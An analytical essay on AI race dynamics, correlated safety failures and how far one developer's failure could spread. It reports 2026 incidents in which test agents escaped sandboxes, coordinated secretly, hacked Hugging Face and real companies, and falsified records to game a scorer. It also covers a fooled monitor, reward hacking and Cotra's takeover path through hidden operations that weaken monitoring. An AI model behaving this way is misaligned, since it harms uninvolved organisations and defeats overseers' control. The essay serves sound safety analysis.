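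Supporters of racing can reply that better AI speeds up safety research, because it gives researchers more realistic systems to study and can do some of the work itself. Suppose racing doubles the growth of the leader's safety range to 4 levels a year. The leader can then build level 30 safely after four years, which is two years before a rival that doesn't race would build it, but a year after a rival that does. So the case for racing depends on how much it speeds up safety work and whether it also speeds up the rival.

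Carlsmith suggests a compromise in which developers save most of their restraint for the period when AI is strong enough to transform safety research but still too weak to overpower humanity. But Carlsmith thinks people are right to distrust a developer that plans to race toward the dangerous point and slow down only at the last moment, since it will have built up a lot of momentum by then.

Estimates differ on how much time the leader needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over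 China is "nowhere near that long". If Lifland is right, the United States can't gain enough time by using its lead alone. But if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, Lifland would still have the United States use that lead to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

Carlsmith calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead". Its great advantage is that a single cautious developer can do it without anyone else's agreement. But if every developer races to get a lead to burn later, none may end up with much of a lead.

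### Whether the leader could stop everyone else

Even a leader with safe AI might not be strong enough to control its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with AI at level 30 might dominate a country with AI at level 15 but not a country with AI at level 29. Rivals could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model or training their own on its outputs, or they could sabotage its data centres. Aschenbrenner also worries about theft and expects China to match American AI unless American companies improve their security.

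A possible answer is that self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that this is also when the leader would be most likely to lose control of its AI, and then nobody would have the advantage. So the faster the leader pulls away, the more its plan depends on having already solved alignment.

Stopping the others once would not be enough either. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a developer with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half. The leader would have to search for smaller and smaller projects, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance this might require "extremely scary in itself". Policing the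 world is also a weakest-link problem, because one hidden project in the country where the leader is least able to enforce its rules could be enough to defeat the effort.

### Whether others would accept it

A country with the power to stop every dangerous AI project could also use that power for other ends. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient robots and never again have to fear a coup. An elected government with the same machines could do this too, if it decided not to give up power. Concentration of power is one of Carlsmith's main concerns about enforced restraint, even when a democracy does the enforcing. Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely be given full control of such AI, and wants checks on both.

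Within a country, a regulator can restrain developers without having powerful AI of its own, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith sees no equivalent between countries, because the United States and China would struggle to find inspectors they both trusted with their secrets. But Carlsmith doesn't think this rules out relying on a careful leader, since restraint that let authoritarian states pull ahead could also end in permanent tyranny.

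Rivals who believe that the leader's AI will let it dominate them may attack its data centres before they find out how it will behave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore count preventive war among the dangers of racing. They score the possible outcomes for two countries that each choose whether to race. On the usual view, racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the added danger, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a decisive lead is uncertain.

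They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. Yet with these scores, a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, since it gets the same 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Their case therefore also needs the claim, which they defend, that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they saw no true race under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. Talk of a race could then help start one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to *Situational Awareness*, makes the same complaint about that work's appeals to national security.

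## The view that risks add up and every developer's care counts

A third view is that each developer adds its own share to the danger and no single developer is decisive. Any developer that takes more care therefore makes everyone somewhat safer, whatever the others do.

Amodei defended a version of this view in November 2026. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, though some people talk as if building it were a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well the developer can inspect its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei believes good choices can make these risks very small, though never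 zero.

MIRI disagrees because it expects a careful builder of superintelligence to fail almost as surely as a careless one. Amodei gives no figures that would settle the disagreement. But if care does lower a developer's risk, simple arithmetic shows how much everyone else benefits.

### The risk from ten developers

Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a global catastrophe over some period. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − pᵢ. Suppose the developers' failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that they all avoid catastrophe is then the product of these figures, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

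P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

or 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) for short.

If ten developers each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is 9.6%. If one of them is lax and carries a 30% risk, the total is 36%. Eliminating the risk from the other nine would lower the total only to 30%, while making the lax one as careful as the rest would bring it back to 9.6%.

So effort is best spent on the lax developer. Raising it to the others' standard would remove about 26 percentage points of risk, and may be easy if it can copy what the others have already worked out. But the others may have no influence over it, and in that case their own care still reduces the risk. If all nine of them were perfectly safe, the risk would fall by 6 percentage points, which is a lot when the catastrophe might kill everyone.

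The view that risks add up is compatible with the idea that a single failed system decides the outcome, however many others stay under control. Nobody knows in advance which developer will fail, and each one that lowers its own risk improves the odds that none will.

On a logarithmic scale the risks add up exactly, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln(1 − P) = −ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − … − ln(1 − pₙ).

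Each careful developer contributes 0.010 to this sum and the lax one contributes 0.357, about four fifths of the total of 0.447. Measured this way, safety from AI catastrophe is a summation good, but the lax developer could make most of the available improvement.

The others' care matters less as the lax developer becomes more dangerous. If the lax developer's risk were 90%, making the other nine developers' systems perfectly safe would lower the total risk only from 91% to 90%. At 100%, nothing the nine did to their own systems would change the total, and MIRI's conclusion would follow.

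The formula also helps to test Anthropic's founding idea that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by joining it. Adding an eleventh developer with a 1% risk raises the total risk from 36.1% to 36.7%. To offset this, the newcomer would have to influence the lax developer enough to cut its risk from 30% to about 29.3%. That doesn't sound hard, but Amodei admits that a company at the front of the field, where its example carries the most weight, also speeds the field up.

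### When failures have a common cause

Some companies take precautions that others don't. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law.

Partial compliance gives more or less protection depending on whether the developers' failures are independent. Suppose a safety standard lowers a developer's risk from 10% to 1%, and only some of the ten developers follow it. The right-hand column below shows the opposite extreme from independence, in which anything that causes a careful developer to fail also causes every less careful one to fail.

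| Developers that follow the standard | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if failures are perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 10% |
| Five | 44% | 10% |
| Nine | 18% | 10% |
| All ten | 9.6% | 1% |

Each developer that complies lowers the total risk if failures are independent. But if failures are perfectly correlated, the weakest-link rule applies again. The total risk then equals the highest single risk, so compliance by the first nine developers doesn't lower it until the tenth complies too. The true figures presumably lie somewhere between the two columns, because developers use similar but not identical methods.

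The right-hand column also contains lower figures, because failures that always happen together amount to one catastrophe instead of several. These lower figures are not reassuring, since correlation can also raise the risk from each developer.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain how correlated failures weaken defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several safeguards so that one can fail without causing an accident. Many developers rely on this practice. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 10%, and nine of the ten are useless. Correlation between safeguards is harmful because an accident happens only when they all fail, whereas one developer's failure is enough to cause one.

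Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The three cheapest techniques are training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found that these three share almost all of their weaknesses. All three might fail if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were hardly easier than producing it. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses would make AI less capable or take far more human labour, so companies in a race are unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on theoretical argument than on experiments.

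A developer with two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time might therefore believe its risk is 1% when it is closer to 10%. If all ten developers made this mistake but failed independently of one another, the total risk would be 65% instead of the 9.6% they expected.

Shared methods also weaken the hope that well-behaved AI systems will keep a rogue one in check. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that training techniques common to the whole industry may fail "in a correlated way", and that most systems may derive from a few base models. The systems meant to provide defence could then go wrong at the same time as the one they were supposed to stop.

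On the other hand, when models from different developers have the same flaw, the developers can share a fix. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told a model not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After cheating, the model began to misbehave in other ways, as if it now saw itself as a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help the developers understand the tasks.

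Amodei doesn't expect every developer to take such care. He writes in the same essay that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and he concludes that only legislation can deal with them. He would start with laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, like those California and New York have passed.

### Defences outside the AI companies

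The calculations so far leave out anything that might stop a developer's failure from becoming a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put most of their hope in such safeguards in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, and want societies to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep working.

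Narayanan and Kapoor don't think developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. Nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether the user is selling something or stealing passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and better-trained staff can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message. Similarly, a supplier that screens orders for dangerous biological materials can obstruct a terrorist whether or not the terrorist used AI.

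Such defences could make a lax developer much less important. In the earlier example, suppose they stop nine out of ten failures from becoming catastrophes. The lax developer's risk falls from 30% to 3%, each careful developer's falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the total falls from 36% to 3.9%, although no developer has become more careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption to help, because organisations try out new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it any real power. A company that neglects safety may also suffer for it. Cruise rolled out self-driving cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety.

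They argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, so countries have little reason to compete by lowering their safety standards. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never led to an arms race. Their argument excludes military AI. In effect, they deny that the typical AI failure is a weakest-link problem.

Their policy approach therefore differs from MIRI's. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers would reduce the number who could fail, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would create single points of failure. If many applications depend on the same model, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leaked model could also undo the restriction, and a society that had relied on the restriction might have few other defences.

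Experience with other dangerous systems gives this view some support. *How Complex Systems Fail* is a short treatise by Cook, a doctor, on fields such as transport, healthcare and power generation. Cook observes that a catastrophe requires several failures together, because layers of defence stop most single failures, but adds that these systems always contain hidden flaws and that disaster is never far away. Their defences also developed over many years, partly in response to accidents that people survived.

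For AI, many of the defences don't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan, also writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the US government's record on resilience is poor, and that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They still prefer resilience to restrictions, which they think can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. So the assumption that outside defences stop nine failures in ten is closer to what these researchers hope to build than to what societies have now.

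Slow adoption can't help if an AI system does harm before its developer releases it. After OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of AI agents during tests, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that much of their view has held up, partly because the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while still far from causing serious harm.

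A harder question is whether any outside defence would work against superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an article in the magazine Asterisk published jointly with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses humans. Both groups agreed that alignment should not be the only line of defence, but the forecasters expect the other defences to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would not fit a world in which AI matched the best humans at virtually everything within the next decade, but they don't expect that to happen. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan likewise defends the framework "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance because AI starts to improve itself.

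The case for resilience is therefore strongest for misuse and ordinary accidents, and weakest for the disaster that worries MIRI most. If the outside defences stopped nine out of ten failures of present-day AI but none by a superintelligence, the total risk from superintelligence in the example would still be 36%, not 3.9%.

### Small risks over many years

Even a low risk becomes a high one if developers keep taking it. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Ten developers that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year produce a combined hazard rate of about 1% a year. If that rate never changes, the chance of catastrophe reaches 39% after 50 years, passes 50% after about 70 years, and reaches 63% after a century. If every developer halved its risk, the chance would take about 140 years to pass 50%.

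So if the hazard rate is constant, care delays a catastrophe but doesn't make anyone permanently safe. The long-run risk is much lower if the rate keeps falling. If it starts at 1% and drops by a tenth of its value every year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens stays below 10%. Partial compliance is most valuable if people use the extra time to lower the rate further, through better alignment methods or stronger outside defences.

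Harms can add up as well as probabilities. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually push society past a critical threshold. In the accumulative case, every developer that does less damage keeps society further from the threshold, even if other developers don't change. Narayanan and Kapoor take such gradual harms very seriously but doubt they would threaten humanity's existence.

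Humanity could not recover from a decisive catastrophe. After a plane crash, engineers can redesign the aircraft and make later flights safer, but after human extinction nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Careful developers would have improved the odds in every year before the catastrophe, but their care could not have made up for a rival that kept taking a large risk.

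## Whether one developer's failure would reach everyone

The three views disagree first about how far a single failure would spread. MIRI expects one misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary defences to stop most failures early. The question became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI systems being tested broke into real companies' computers and investigators traced how far they got.

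### Three kinds of harm

The harms from an AI failure differ in how far they reach and whether anyone can undo them:

- **Local harm** affects the developer, its customers and perhaps a few people around them. A system that deletes its owner's files is an example.
- **Containable harm** spreads to people who had nothing to do with the developer, but somebody can halt it before it reaches everyone. Computer worms have been like this.
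- **Irreversible harm to everyone** reaches the whole world before anybody can stop it and leaves nobody able to repair the damage. Human extinction is the clearest case.

Only irreversible harm to everyone makes safety from AI a strict weakest-link good. If harm stays local, a developer's precautions protect its own customers whatever other developers do. If harm spreads, a careless developer makes everyone less safe, but the milder weaker-link rule fits better when others can limit the damage.

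A developer's failure can do permanent harm without reaching everyone. If a person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, the death is irreversible, but it doesn't endanger the rest of the world.

Whether people can contain a harm depends partly on how quickly they respond compared with how quickly it spreads. Suppose an AI system copies itself from computer to computer, and the number of infected computers doubles every 12 hours. If defenders stop it after two days, it has reached 16 computers. If they take 12 days, it has reached almost 17 million, assuming it can find that many with weak security. If the number doubled only every three days, the system would reach just 16 computers in 12 days.

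Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. A monitor that raises the alarm a day late can still help against a reversible threat, but an irreversible threat requires a safeguard that acts beforehand.

### When one company allows what others refuse

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Other leading companies' chatbots generally refused such requests, but those refusals did little to protect the people pictured. Their protection followed the weakest-link rule in this respect, because anyone who wanted an image needed only one tool that would make it.

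Bengio and colleagues list such imagery among the well-documented misuses of AI, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

The harm was serious, and victims can't take back images that strangers have saved. But it was limited in ways that a global catastrophe would not be. Somebody had to ask for each image, and an image of one person did not produce images of others. The total harm therefore grew with the number of images, as under a summation rule, and a company that refused to make them at least added nothing to it. Grok's developer also kept control of the tool and restricted the feature in January, the same month that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

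Developers can also act against users who get past their models' refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, cyberattacks and attempts at biological misuse. Someone who loses access to one company's model can try another's, so these disruptions protect more people when the company also warns others. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

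### The break-in at Hugging Face

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, but AI systems can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, running them as agents, which are AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on sealed-off test environments to contain them. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

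Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

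According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also misused accounts at other companies.

OpenAI did nothing to stop the attack while it was happening because it didn't know about it, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The agents' activity died down after many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the tests, 12 days after agents had first reached the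 internet. By then, other agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI shut down the main model involved on 25 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. On 27 June, its staff traced unusual network activity to agents in the same kind of test, but advised that there was no need to stop it.

People contained this harm. But it reached a company that had no part in the test, and the developer responsible took more than a week to learn what its agents had done.

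### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic followed OpenAI's disclosure with a similar one on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth case, from January. In all four, the instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set it up wrongly and left it connected.

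| Model | How far it went |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |

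The research model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic re-ran the same episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no sign that they had worked with other agents, tried to hide what they did or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

These narrow aims seem to have limited the damage more than any action by Anthropic, which learned of all four incidents only afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the January incident. Anthropic found that incident in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

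Safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the tests might have prevented much of this. The company calculates that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it has released, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated written claims that nothing around it was real.

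The incidents at both companies show that a developer's failure can spread beyond the developer. They are much weaker evidence that a failure would reach everyone. Even the largest incident affected only a few organisations, and the agents involved were trying to pass a test, which gave them no reason to spread as widely as they could.

### Whether defenders can keep up

A failure is easier to contain if careful developers' models can find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Tests in 2026 showed that models were rapidly getting better at attack. In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended simulated company network. On 1 December, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest such network it had built, which had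 strong security and no planted way in.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

No security measure in the network stopped either model, though the simulation kept the attack away from real systems. But the attack was easier because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network while they attacked, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

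*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the security company Irregular, was less alarming. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. AISI's test could not reveal this weakness because its network had no active defenders to avoid.

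AISI nevertheless thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that rating by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Defenders can use the same abilities. If an attacker can break into a network for $168, a company can run a demanding test of its own network for the same amount. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol while it delayed the release of Astra. This is one way a careful leader can use its lead to protect other people. Many defenders had complained that leading models often refused to help them. A lax developer's model might refuse nobody, so attackers could get its help without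 vetting.

Finding a flaw is also only the first step. The weeks around the Hugging Face attack give two examples from OpenAI's own network:

- **Unknown flaws.** On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked a weakness that agents had exploited in a software service and reported it to the service's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July. From the next day, agents used a different flaw in the same service, which nobody had known about, to reach the internet.
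- **Known flaws.** On 19 July, agents took control of a machine through a flaw that was already public but still present on that machine.

Some arithmetic shows why defenders need to be much faster than attackers. Suppose a network has n flaws. Attackers find and use each one at rate a, and defenders find and repair it at rate d. If the two searches are random and independent, attackers get to a given flaw first with probability a/(a + d). The chance that they win the race for at least one flaw is

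1 − (d/(a + d))ⁿ.

A single layer of defence is a small-scale weakest-link good, because one unrepaired flaw is enough to let attackers in. With 50 flaws and defenders who work 20 times as fast as attackers, the attackers still have a 91% chance of getting in. If the defenders are 100 times as fast, the chance falls to 39%.

Several layers of defense help a great deal. If attackers must get through three independent layers with 50 flaws each, their chance of success is 76% against the slower defenders and 6% against the faster ones. The advantage is smaller if the layers share weaknesses, which Dung and Mai warned could be true of alignment techniques.

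Evidence on the real rates of attack and repair is missing. AISI and Irregular measured how well models attack, and we can infer little from that about how quickly thousands of organisations can install repairs. The 2026 tests therefore don't establish whether attack or defence is gaining overall, but they suggest that an organisation that takes weeks to make repairs now faces much more capable and cheaper attackers than it did in April.

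### What present-day failures reveal about superintelligence

Present-day failures have stayed limited partly because the models' capabilities are limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the misalignment of its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

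METR based this relatively brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that its comments did not change the conclusions.

Protection that depends on weak capabilities will disappear as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

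Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how such a change could turn a containable failure into a takeover. Agents would first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers, then draw newer, more capable models into it and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of how the company built later systems. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those systems.

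Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes that the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier. This is a personal judgement, not a measured probability. If the path is realistic, people would have several chances to intervene before the harm became irreversible. Many of those chances would fall to the company where the failure began, so everyone else would depend on how carefully that company looked for it.

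The July agents' behavior didn't test whether people would notice a hidden operation, because the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans (Greenblatt 2026, summarizing the METR and Redwood investigation). They tried to falsify records of their actions, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Incidents that come to light are also a biased sample, because any agents that have hidden successfully go uncounted.

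Shutting down the model was also easier in July than it might be in future, because OpenAI controlled the computers that ran it. If a system had working copies of itself on computers around the world, no single company could switch it off, and defenders would have to find every copy.

The 2026 cases show that developers lose control of agents, that the harm reaches other companies, and that detection can take days or months. But we can't infer from them whether people could contain a superintelligence that was trying to escape, because no system involved had that much ability or, as far as anyone could tell, that aim.

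A better test would combine attack with active defence. Evaluators could have the strongest available model try to survive and spread in a large, isolated replica of the internet, while defenders with slightly weaker models tried to find and remove every copy. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how the time needed to remove the attacker compares with the time it needs to spread. If defenders kept winning by a growing margin, even when the attacker's model was well ahead of theirs, it would be reasonable to treat AI failures as containable for longer. If the attacker repeatedly kept a hidden copy alive, MIRI's premise that nobody could stop a superintelligence would become much more plausible, since a superintelligence would presumably do at least as well.

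Success by the defenders would not fully settle the matter, because it would apply only to models as capable as those in the test. A system might also recognise the test and behave differently outside it. Cotra's forecast will provide an earlier, more limited check. In late August 2026, Cotra expected that by about the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

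## How many developers would have to comply

Even if one failure could affect everyone, getting every developer to take care might be easy or hopeless, depending on how many developers there are. Three companies could meet and agree on terms, but thousands could not. Judging by Varian's model, a larger and more varied group is also more likely to include a developer with little reason to be careful. The relevant number is how many organisations could build a dangerous system, which is far smaller than the number that build AI of some kind.

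### The inputs and who controls them

A company that wants to build a leading model needs advanced chips, data centres, money, skilled staff and good training methods. Chips have the fewest suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind. The chips also need a special type of fast memory, which comes mainly from South Korea.

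Researchers often measure computing power against the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000, or less than 4% as much. American export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

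A few governments could therefore restrain a lax developer without its consent by blocking chip sales to it. But the existing controls have gaps. A teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates that this remote access is equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Governments can also loosen the controls. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by the American think tank CFR, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

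Data centres are nearly as concentrated as chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. One of China's largest sites is Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

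Few organisations can pay for sites like these. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports. Competition for skilled researchers is so intense that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hand-delivered soup, along with enormous pay offers, to some of those he hoped to hire. Methods are the hardest input to keep secret, because researchers publish papers and change employers.

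Scarce chips limit the number of developers less than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Cloud companies own much of the rest and could rent it to a newcomer.

### How far behind the others are

Anthropic and OpenAI currently lead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of the 169 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates, so a five-point lead is worth roughly four months. It didn't last that long. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index the same month, according to Hong (2026),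 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Google is usually counted as the third member of the leading group. In May, Epoch AI judged that it was behind the other two at long programming tasks but still in the race, while Meta was spending heavily to catch up. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts America's three champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

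Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models. The developer of such a model releases its trained parameters (its "weights"), so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far these trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. AISI, the British institute, has measured the same gap in hacking, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. The estimates differ, but nearly all are well under a year:

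| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, for hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| The same, for hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
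| The same, on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between the last two rows is a reason to distrust the smallest estimates. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests, but not on questions they have never seen.

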